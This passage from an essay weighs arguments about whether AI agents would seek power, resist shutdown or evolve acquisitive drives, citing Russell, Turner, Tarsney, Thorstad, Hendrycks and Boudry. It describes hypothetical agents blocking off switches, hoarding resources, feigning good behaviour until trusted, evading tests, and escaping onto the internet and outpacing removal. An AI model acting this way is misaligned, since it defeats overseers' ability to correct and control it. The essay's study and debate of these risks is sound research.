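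Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan in reality, because they might retaliate or might have built other robots to protect themselves. In the example, a 5 per cent chance that retaliation would stop the robot would make pressing the button worse than leaving it alone. Zador added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could survive in gentler ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had only described the best plan in his own example. He also said that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

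LeCun thought that designers could easily prevent the problem. He argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, and that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or leave themselves no way to add them later. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or use a second machine built only to defeat it. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but gives no reason to expect carmakers to leave out the brakes.

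Russell replied that people give machines the wrong goals all the time, and he cited social media systems that choose posts to get as many clicks as possible. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, because the company had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of engineers noticing a problem and fixing it.

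Both were right about part of the example. Facebook did choose a harmful goal and was able to change it. But the system that selected posts could not try to stop its engineers from changing its goal. A more capable agent might have the means and a reason to resist, since a new goal could prevent it from achieving the old one.

Zador agreed that giving AI the right values was important and that nobody had solved the problem. LeCun accepted that people cannot predict every consequence of a fixed goal, so they must be able to change it. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, granted that people have much more control over a machine's goals than over one another's, but thought that future systems might become clever enough to defeat that control. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining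 risk to humanity's survival.

LeCun still did not believe there was a high risk that people would accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He also argued that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. That argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because companies now run agents that plan and act over many steps.

Nobody in the exchange claimed that AI would have an evolved drive to dominate, and Russell had deliberately left such drives out of his example. LeCun gave one general reason to think that seeking power as a means to other goals would be a weak motive. If it were as strong as a built-in drive, he argued, intelligent animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another too. But an orangutan that feeds alone would gain little from controlling others, which could explain its lack of interest. If so, the example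 is not evidence about agents that would find power useful.

Alex Turner concluded in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants had not significantly changed their minds. Turner thought they should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, given the goals an AI might have and the world it would act in, or how likely an AI is to learn to seek power during training.

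## Would an agent seek power and resources merely as a means?

Russell's coffee robot disables the human to make the coffee slightly more likely to arrive, not because it values power. Real agents might behave similarly if gathering power were usually the best plan and training tended to produce agents that follow such plans. Turner thought the Facebook debate had neglected both conditions, and several researchers have tried to study them mathematically.

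### The argument and what it assumes

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with harmless goals could still be harmful. He listed several "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI, including one to improve itself. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He did not mean that an AI would value things like self-improvement for their own sake. If it improved itself only to do its task better, self-improvement would be an instrumental goal.

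Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue whatever helps with a wide range of goals. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists survival, resources, information and greater intelligence among the usual candidates. On survival, Russell argued that an agent sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it's dead. Another candidate is keeping one's present goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would resist becoming one that wants as few as possible, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

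In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) stresses that the argument that an agent would seek power as a means rests on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with people.

The argument needs four premises:

- **Lasting goals.** The agent cares about results that lie some way in the future, so it matters what it will be able to do later.
- **Foresight.** The agent can predict that more resources would help, and can act on the prediction.
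- **An advantage to having more.** The extra resources would improve the result by more than it costs to get them.
- **No stronger reason against.** The agent has no other goal, rule or aversion that outweighs the gain.

The warehouse agent could fail to meet any one of them. If it cares only about tomorrow's schedule, it has no use for processors next month. If it cannot foresee the holiday rush, it will not prepare for it. Forty processors may produce the same schedule as ten. Even if the extra ones would help, the agent may care that the hospital needs them more.

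Companies are trying to build agents that can plan ahead and work on long projects, so the first two premises will probably become easier to meet. Most of the dispute is about the other two.

### A fork with one end or three

Turner and his colleagues tried to work out how often the advantage exists. They modeled the world as a set of situations connected by possible moves. A goal gives each situation a value, and the agent follows the best possible plan for its goal. They asked which moves would be best for most goals.

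Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent will stay forever. The right path leads to a junction, from which it can choose any of three other end states. Only the end states matter to the agent. If we draw their four values independently from the same distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is the best move with probability 3/4.

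The result does not depend on drawing values that way. Any four different numbers, such as 9, 5, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The largest is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so three times as many goals favour the junction. Turner and colleagues use this kind of reshuffling to make claims about "most" goals. If one part of the world contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another part, and more, at least half of the reshuffled goals will favour the larger part.

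They define power as the average value an agent could achieve across many goals. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent can expect 0.5 from the single end state. It can expect 0.75 from the junction, because it can pick the best of three. (This 0.75 is an average value, not the probability of 3/4 above.)

Shutdown in such a model is usually an end state the agent can never leave, like the one on the left. In the video game Pac-Man, a more complicated example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a player who escapes can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Escaping is better under most ways of assigning values to the outcomes, even though most of those valuations look nothing like the game's normal scoring.

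More power is not always better, however. Suppose a traveller can go to an airport with flights to three cities or to a nearby railway station with trains to two of them. The airport offers more choice, but if she is equally likely to want each city, the station will be quicker two times out of three. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a similar formal example in which the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals.

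The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that there are finitely many situations, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it never makes a mistake. The result about shutdown further assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares mainly about the next few minutes might enter a dead end if it offered high reward at the start.

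Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that sufficiently farsighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would take power away from other agents.

### What changes when the agent is trained

No real agent makes perfect choices, but an imperfect one could still tend to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the requirement of perfection with a much weaker one, that the agent's way of making decisions be *retargetable*, meaning that changing what it aims at can redirect its choices. At the fork, moving the highest value from one end state to another can still redirect an agent that picks the best end state nine times out of ten and otherwise moves at random. Since more of the end states are on the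 right, most goals will still send the agent right.

But developers do not pick an agent's goals at random. They reward some behaviour and penalise the rest, which should make some goals much more likely than others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the result still holds when training shapes an agent's goals in this way.

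Krakovna and Kramar started from the premise that an agent's behaviour in training usually fits several goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fitted the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call a goal *training-compatible* if the agent's behaviour in training is optimal for it.

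Now suppose the agent enters a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not fix the values of places the agent never visited. Under one goal compatible with the training, shutdown might be worth 5 and some activity that the agent could keep returning to might be worth 0. Swapping the two values produces another goal that fits the training just as well, but under which the agent should carry on. If there are n such activities, each goal that makes shutdown the better choice has at least n counterparts that make carrying on better. Avoiding shutdown is therefore the better choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or about 91 per cent when there are ten activities.

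This improves on counting every conceivable goal, but several of the model's assumptions favour survival. The agent collects the value of an activity every time it returns to it, but the value of shutdown only once. No situation can have a negative value, so the agent can never shut down to avoid further losses. The model also assumes that the agent has learned a goal and that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely. In practice, training might favour simple goals, or those that people write about most.

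The proof also requires that the agent cannot return from the new situation to anything it met in training, and that it never met shutdown in training. The proof therefore does not apply to an agent that practised shutting down when asked. Krakovna and Kramar list most of these assumptions and hope that others will relax them.

### When power is a default goal

Tarsney, a philosopher, asks how much of the argument holds without such specific assumptions about rewards and the environment. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how likely it can make each one. He then considers an agent that prefers some outcomes to others and maximises its expected success, but we know almost nothing else about its goals.

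If one position offers everything that another does and something extra, this agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position would let the agent do better whatever it wanted, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some sacrifice or risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to being useful for every goal, although Tarsney admits that treating them as fully so is an idealisation. Survival is usually useful too, because an agent that stays alive can normally do nothing, with much the same result as if it had died, or do many other things.

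But real choices almost always close some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking every position by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four, and one position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best average result for two kinds of agent.

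| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that mainly wants to avoid one bad outcome should choose to rule that outcome out, while an agent that mainly wants its favourite outcome should choose to make that outcome likelier. So we can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

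Tarsney concludes that power is a default goal to some extent, but that this may predict little about how agents behave in a world like ours, where many others can resist and seeking power is risky. It predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything would help with almost any goal. Even then, an agent might not seek power if it already expected a very good result or if the attempt would require giving up too much.

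An agent might also dislike seeking power, just as some people dislike giving orders. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the possibility of aversion does not remove the general tendency to seek power. This reply depends on our knowing nothing about the agent's preferences, but developers try to make agents averse to taking control. If they often succeed, we have good reason to expect less power-seeking than in agents with random goals. Tarsney leaves open how often they will succeed.

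### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often treat three different claims as if they were one:

- power would help agents achieve many different goals;
- many agents would actually pursue power;
- many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

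Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He would want world domination even less. An agent could likewise value having more computing power without being willing to harm anyone to get it.

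A common reply is that developers may fail to give AI systems goals that match human values. Thorstad accepts that small failures are likely, but argues that a system that slightly overvalues people's drinking of green tea would not overthrow humanity. It would do so only if it gave far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to something else that no harm to people could outweigh it. He thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect such extreme failures.

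Thorstad discusses Russell's example of an AI that tries to cure cancer as fast as possible by giving everyone alive tumours so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would do this, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that developers no longer have to write an AI's goals as a single crude instruction. The answer is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do, since someone can explain why an act is wrong and still do it. Thorstad notes that GPT-4o was far from the best model available.

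His objections to the theorem are stronger. One is that avoiding shutdown falls well short of taking over the world. An agent might block its off switch to keep counting whales, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such an agent would also take other agents' resources. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow points out that disempowering people could close options too, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

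Thorstad also proposes a simple remedy, which he calls Dreamland. Instead of a single shutdown state, designers could offer the agent a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, which it could never leave. In the example of the fork, replacing the left end state with a thousand sheep-counting states would make the left path best for 1,000 out of every 1,003 goals. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland. If they would, the danger is easy to avoid. Otherwise, presumably because an intelligent agent would see little difference between the ways of counting sheep, counting states is a poor way to predict an agent's choices, including whether it would accept shutdown.

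A defender could reply that the world outside Dreamland differs in ways that agents are much more likely to care about. That is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to avoid such judgements.

Thorstad also objects that the number of reshuffled goals that favour avoiding shutdown does not tell us how likely an agent is to have one of them. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would turn him into a robber, but his upbringing did not make the two sets of values equally likely. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most reshufflings will favour a crime, but he becomes no more likely to commit one.

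Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this, since they count only goals that fit the agent's training. But they still get their figure of n/(n + 1) by treating those goals as equally likely. Whether a trained agent would seek power depends on how training selects among goals that would all have earned the same reward, and none of the theorems describes that process. Carlsmith thinks we should expect capable planners with flawed goals to show some tendency to seek power. He grants, however, that this tendency may not be very hard to train away, because developers can try to prevent it, whereas no one did during evolution.

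The theorems are therefore a poor basis for predicting catastrophe. But Thorstad does not deny that agents would often seek modest amounts of power, and he writes that it would be unsurprising if they sought a better position for achieving their goals. An agent could quietly hold on to spare processors without having extreme values, if the processors might help with its task and it cared too little about whoever else needs them.

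### Goals that expire

In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry disputes the premise that an agent's goals are lasting. He proposes goals that have a time limit and apply only while the system is running.

This could work for the coffee robot. Suppose it judges each plan only by what would happen if nobody switched it off. Pressing the button and leaving it alone would then both score 1, so the robot would have no reason to press it. With even a small penalty for pressing, leaving the button alone would score higher.

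Small differences in the condition can have large effects. If designers gave the robot a full point for being switched off, and it had only a 90 per cent chance of delivering the coffee, it would do better to provoke someone into switching it off.

A time limit alone does less to curb power-seeking. An agent that must finish a schedule by midnight has no reason to stockpile processors for next year, but it may still have reason to resist a shutdown at eleven. Some jobs also have no natural end. A company that wants an agent to run its warehouse for years may not want one that plans only to the end of each day.

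Developers also may not be able to choose an agent's goals so precisely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable systems will probably develop some goals that apply far beyond the tasks they trained on. If so, an instruction to care only about today's work might be just one of several influences on the agent. Boudry expects that careful design can prevent such goals, and he calls today's agents a "hot mess", too incoherent to have stable aims. Incoherence would make long-term hoarding less likely, but it also makes agents bad at their jobs, so companies are trying to get rid of it.

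### Too many futures to calculate

Heylighen thinks no agent could choose its means by calculating the best route to a single goal. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Over 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life offers far more possibilities than chess.

He applies this to an AI whose goal is to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a task that no amount of computing could finish. The AI would have to find the best response to earthquakes, rust, termites, nesting birds, sunspots and every person alive. These responses would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops the termites but brings rust.

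Heylighen is right that no agent could find the perfect plan, but it may not need one. Chess engines beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, by looking some way ahead and roughly estimating which positions are good. An agent could use similar rules of thumb for resources. In fact, money and spare electricity are useful largely because nobody can list every obstacle in advance. A household keeps savings because it does not know whether the boiler or the car will break down first. Turner and Tadepalli also found that a range of imperfect decision-making methods, including some that involve chance, tend to produce power-seeking.

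His other objection is more persuasive. Animals and people have many values that limit one another, rather than one overriding goal, as when a hungry person on a diet stops after one slice of cake. Heylighen argues that a useful AI must have such a mix of values too, and that language models already do, because they learned from texts by people with many different values. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory looks for steps that are plausible and acceptable as well as effective, so it would never suggest using human flesh.

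This is a good reason to doubt that such a system would convert the planet into paperclips, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would collect more than it needs. Renting a second warehouse or asking for a larger budget is ordinary in business, and few people would object to it on moral grounds. People also have many competing values, and some still accumulate fortunes.

### How a means differs from a drive

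An agent that gathers resources as a means could look much like a person or animal with an evolved drive, but the two should behave differently in four ways.

| | Instrumental goal | Evolved drive |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop when the agent has enough? | Yes, when more would cost more than it adds | Sometimes: appetite for food fills up, but the desire for rank may not |
| Does it disappear when useless? | Yes, once the agent recognises this | Often not |
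| Does it depend on relative rank? | Only when others compete for something the agent needs | Yes for status, but not necessarily for resources |
| How does it respond to a credible limit? | The agent works within the limit or finds another means to its goal | The animal or person may hold back, but the desire remains |

How much is enough depends on the costs the agent takes into account. Suppose a storm is certain to cut the warehouse's electricity, a finished schedule is worth £10,000, and a generator costs £200 but fails to start one time in ten. One generator gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of finishing. A second raises this to 99 per cent, which is worth an extra £900. A third raises it to 99.9 per cent, which is worth only £90, so the agent should stop at two. If the agent's goal took no account of money, a third generator would still help a little, and so would a fourth. If an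 agent treats resources as free, its instrumental goal can therefore be as insatiable as the desire for rank.

Usefulness is easier to test, because supervisors can show the agent that extra resources would not help. But the agent might be slow to believe this, and an error-prone agent could keep collecting resources out of habit.

An agent can pursue power without wanting to outrank anyone, because one agent's gain need not be another's loss. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has complete power over the pizza. When people want different toppings and will not give way, one person's power limits another's. Two warehouse agents bidding for the last ten processors are in that position, so each has reason to care about the other's budget. But if the company bought more processors, an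 agent that only wanted to finish its schedule would stop caring about its rival's budget.

Limits can restrain both an agent that seeks resources only as a means and one that has a drive for them, though the drive may require a stronger limit. Suppose an agent has to finish a schedule, and breaking a cap on processors would gain it 10 points towards that goal, while getting caught would lose it 100. If it values processors only as a means, it should obey when the chance of getting caught is above 10 per cent. If it also valued having them for their own sake at 40 points, it would obey only when the chance was above 50 per cent. Neither agent would be restrained by a limit it could easily evade. An agent without the drive is also easier to supervise, because giving it another way to finish the schedule can remove its reason to break the cap.

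### Status as a means

The usual lists of convergent goals leave out status, but it can be as useful as money. People share more information with a respected person, accept her proposals sooner and are more willing to help her. An agent that has to work with others might therefore seek a good reputation, even if it did not care about being admired.

Suppose the warehouse agent has promised a supplier that it will unload a lorry by noon, and keeping the promise would cost £300 in overtime. If the supplier gives reliable customers priority worth £50 a week, the agent recovers the cost after six weeks. An agent that expects to deal with the supplier for a year should keep the promise, but one that cares only about today's costs should break it. Building a reputation, like building up a stock of processors, is worthwhile only for an agent whose goals extend far enough into the future to benefit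 from it.

This reputation would resemble prestige, because the supplier gives its favours voluntarily. An agent might also gain something like dominance if it regularly cancelled orders from suppliers that refused its terms, since others might give way to avoid losing its business. This would work best against small suppliers with few other customers, just as dominant animals can take the most from subordinates that have nowhere else to go.

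Reputation also requires others to recognise the agent when they meet it again. Many copies of the same language model can work at once, and customers may know them all by one name. If one copy breaks a promise, customers may trust the others less too. A copy has little reason to protect the shared name if it cares only about its own task, but good reason if it cares about the company's sales over several years.

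Human supervisors' trust could be even more valuable to an agent, because supervisors decide which tools and accounts it can use. An agent might behave well for months to gain more freedom, then stop once it no longer needed their trust. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns of a similar pattern, in which systems with bad goals follow human preferences only while they expect to be penalised for doing otherwise.

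Supervisors might test warehouse agents for a status drive by publishing a ranking that has no effect on any agent's budget, permissions or future work, and making sure the agents know this. An agent that values its reputation only as a means should make no effort to move up the ranking.

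## Could selection among AI systems breed the drives?

Squirrels inherit a drive to bury nuts, so they do it without foreseeing winter. An AI agent might acquire a drive for resources in a similar way, without working out that resources are useful. If agents that held on to spare processors left more copies than agents that gave them back, later agents would tend to hold on to processors too.

### What counts as offspring?

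In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. None of them requires genes or living things, so they can also apply to languages, car designs and software.

An AI system can have several kinds of offspring.

| What people or programs copy | Where differences come from | What decides which ones multiply |
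|---|---|---|
| A finished model, run many times at once | Almost nowhere, since the weights are identical | Customer demand |
| Fine-tuned versions of a model | Further training on narrower material | Developers, and users who download the version |
| Successor models | Designers' changes to the architecture, data and training | The company, its rivals and its customers |
| An agent's instructions, memories and tools | People, or the agent rewriting them | People, automatic tests or the agent itself |

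A chatbot that holds a million conversations at once runs the same weights in each, so the copies have no differences for selection to act on. Successor models differ much more. A company may train one without reusing any weights, but it usually keeps much of the old design, data and training environments. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this resemblance between generations is enough inheritance for selection to work.

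He relies on an equation by George Price, who also worked with Maynard Smith on animal fights. Let z be how much of a trait an agent has, w the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ the average number of copies. The average of z then changes in one generation by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term is large when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term accounts for any change in the trait, Δz, between an agent and its copies.

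Suppose half of a group of agents hold 10 spare processors each and the other half hold none. Hoarders leave 1.2 copies each on average, and the others leave 1. The first term is 0.5/1.1, so the average rises from 5 spare processors to about 5.45. If nothing else changes, more than 97 per cent of the agents will be hoarders after 20 generations.

If engineers adjust every copy of a hoarder to hold one processor fewer, the second term becomes about −0.55, which outweighs the first, and the average falls slightly. Engineers can therefore reverse the effect of selection by changing the trait directly, which animal breeders could rarely do.

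The equation gives the same answer whether agents copy themselves or a company copies the ones that sell best. Most of the dispute over AI and natural selection is about whether it matters who does the copying.

### Competition among developers

Hendrycks thinks companies and armies will adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and competitors will imitate the successful ones. He expects this competition to favour selfish agents, meaning agents that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A male lion is selfish in this sense when he kills another male's cubs, because he can then mate with their mother sooner and father more cubs of his own, though he knows nothing about genes.

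Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will sometimes do better. As months pass without obvious mistakes, managers stop checking the agents' work and give them bank accounts and authority over staff.

Agents that are hard to remove would also last longer. A company would be more likely to keep an agent if replacing it would disrupt payroll and deliveries than if it could be replaced in an afternoon. An agent with more resources might do its owner's work better, which would encourage others to adopt it. This selection could happen quickly, because software generations can be much shorter than animal generations.

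Natural selection also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts cooperation would protect people. Animals may help those who can return the favour, and people would have little to offer AI systems that were better at everything. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would resemble one another much more than they resembled us. He is more hopeful about incentives, something like a conscience, and coalitions that restrain would-be rulers, as in Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy.

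His definition of selfishness is very broad. It covers AI systems that put people out of work or make users dependent on them, so a good spreadsheet program could count as selfish. He acknowledges that selfishness in this sense differs from seeking power. An agent that hoards resources may leave fewer copies than one that uses them to copy itself. Other traits could spread instead, such as being cheap, being charming or pleading not to be switched off. Selection would favour a drive for resources only where holding more of them led to more copies.

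### Breeding without a wild

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

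They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of *Darwinian spaces*, which places a population on several scales rather than simply classifying it as evolving by natural selection or not. The scales include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be a marginal case of evolution by natural selection.

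AI development differs from most biological evolution in four main ways:

- Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most new variation would probably have to come from designers and not from copying errors.
- Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a useful trait does not stay in the lineage where it first appeared. Bacteria also exchange genes, but most animals inherit almost everything from their parents.
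- Engineers can redesign a system completely, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes.
- People choose which systems to develop and release, and they can predict some of the effects of their choices.

Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. If people stopped controlling which systems reproduced, the systems would "go feral", and blind selection could take over.

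A domesticated system can still be dangerous, depending on what its breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He thinks breeders have less choice than they seem to, because a company that selects for safety may lose to one that selects only for performance. In reply, *The Selfish Machine* compares AI with two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would make it less safe.

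Competition is likely to make AI safer only where buyers suffer from the danger themselves, or where regulators make them pay for it. Airlines meet the first condition, because a passenger who chooses an unsafe airline may die in a crash. But if a warehouse agent grabs extra processors, the company that bought it may benefit while other companies go short.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can go wrong in more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand AI much less well. They do not think either difference would favour a drive to dominate. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genetics, though they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

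A clever system might also hide its selfishness from its breeders until they released it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that such a system would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. To count as evolution, the deception would have to build up over many generations without designers stopping it, and they see no good reason to expect that.

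### What evolved programs have done

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs could copy themselves. He started with one program of 80 instructions. Random errors changed some of the copies, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest and most error-prone programs. Ray set no test for them to pass. A program could multiply only by getting memory and processing time before others did.

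Parasites soon appeared. Some were only about 45 instructions long because they had lost their copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead. They could reproduce faster because they were short. Hosts that resisted the parasites then spread, followed by programs that took processing time from parasites and used it to copy themselves. Ray had not designed any of these strategies.

Tierra shows that blind selection can produce programs that take resources from others, even programs far too simple to plan. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, treats it as a real example of blind digital evolution, but notes that it took place in a sealed environment. Tierra's programs had nothing like rank, and they kept no record of past contests in the way a hen remembers which hens have beaten her. Selection can probably produce a tendency to take resources more easily than a drive for status,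 which requires agents to recognise one another and compare themselves.

Evolution can produce surprises even when people set the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from researchers in the field. In one, evolution was supposed to repair a program that sorted lists, but it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another, a program had to match the answers in a file. It deleted the file and returned nothing, which the test accepted as a match.

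A third example, which bears directly on deception, comes from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, he tested it in a separate environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. Ofria then made the test look like the programs' normal environment, and they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some fast mutants passed the test by luck.

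Those programs had no hidden goal before the test began. Variants that happened to look slow during the test survived, and their descendants became better at looking slow. Deception can therefore evolve in programs that did not start out selfish, which weakens the charge of circularity in *The Selfish Machine*. But Ofria's programs copied themselves for many generations, and he removed only the ones that failed his test. AI developers release far fewer generations, and they can retrain a model when they discover a problem.

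### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about *evolvable AI*, their term for AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. In a *breeder* scenario, people control reproduction and decide which traits to favour. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people lose control.

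These scenarios closely match domestication and blind selection. The three researchers expect an ecosystem to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as Tierra did. They do not think an AI would need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their example of rabies, a simple virus that changes how infected mammals behave. They also argue that a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources that people need.

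Boudry replied to the paper in an essay, a version of which Quillette published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a July letter to PNAS, which the three researchers answered in the same journal. Boudry agrees that an ecosystem of self-copying AI would be dangerous, but he and the researchers disagree about how long breeding can remain under control and whether AI is already close to such an ecosystem.

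### One breeder or many?

The April paper objects that domestication assumes central control. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors help decide which versions spread. The company may select for obedience, but a social media platform might prefer versions that keep people online, and criminals might prefer ones good at attacking computers.

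Boudry replies that having many breeders is normal. In medieval times, thousands of people bred crops and dogs, each with their own preferences, and nobody was in charge. He thinks variety makes AI systems less likely to all become selfish, just as dog breeds have developed in many different directions. A model bred for crime could do great harm, but the harm would come from a criminal's purposes and not from blind evolution.

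He is right that many breeders do not amount to an ecosystem, but their preferences may overlap. Dog owners want hunters, guards and companions, whereas nearly every company that raises chickens for meat wants birds that grow quickly. Most companies that use AI agents want them to finish more work. If extra resources usually helped agents do that, thousands of independent buyers might favour acquisitive agents, even if none of them cared about acquisitiveness.

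### Breeding for intelligence

Animal breeders often selected for traits that had little effect on how easily people could control the animals, such as the colour of a coat or the taste of milk. AI developers select for intelligence, which the three researchers say could reduce the advantage that keeps people in control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers expect more intelligent systems to be better at deceiving people and more likely to do so.

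The comparison leaves out the fact that people also bred animals directly for docility. Aggressive bulls were harder to control than gentle ones, so farmers had good reason to breed from the gentle ones. AI developers can similarly select for both intelligence and obedience. The two aims conflict only if making a system more capable also makes it less obedient, or makes disobedience harder to detect.

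Boudry again cites chess engines as capable systems that are easy to control, although they cannot represent their own shutdown as an agent might. He argues that a desire for dominance would appear only if someone programmed it or blind selection acted for thousands of generations. Greater intelligence would make an existing drive for resources more effective and more dangerous, but it would not explain where the drive came from.

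### When control is imperfect

Antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave those that can resist them, and the survivors multiply. The April paper argues that imperfect control over evolving AI would likewise favour systems that can evade it.

Imagine that 1,000 programs have escaped onto the internet and each makes one copy of itself a day. Security software removes 90 per cent of them every day, but one of them is a variant that is harder to find, and the software catches only 40 per cent of its copies. The number of ordinary programs falls by four-fifths each day, while the number of copies of the variant grows by a fifth. After four days only about four programs remain, but about half of them are copies of the variant, which on average grows to about 240 copies by day 30 and 56,000 by day 60.

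The three researchers conclude that control over reproduction must be absolute, but in the example, removing more than half of the hidden programs each day would be enough to make them decline. Control only has to remove every variant faster than that variant can copy itself, though this is difficult when new variants keep appearing.

Boudry accepts that trying to control feral systems would favour those that evade control, and he thinks they might be impossible to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and obedient AI systems could help hunt feral ones. He acknowledges that early humans are an exception, since they drove many large animals to extinction. But he says those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would face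 capable AI opponents.

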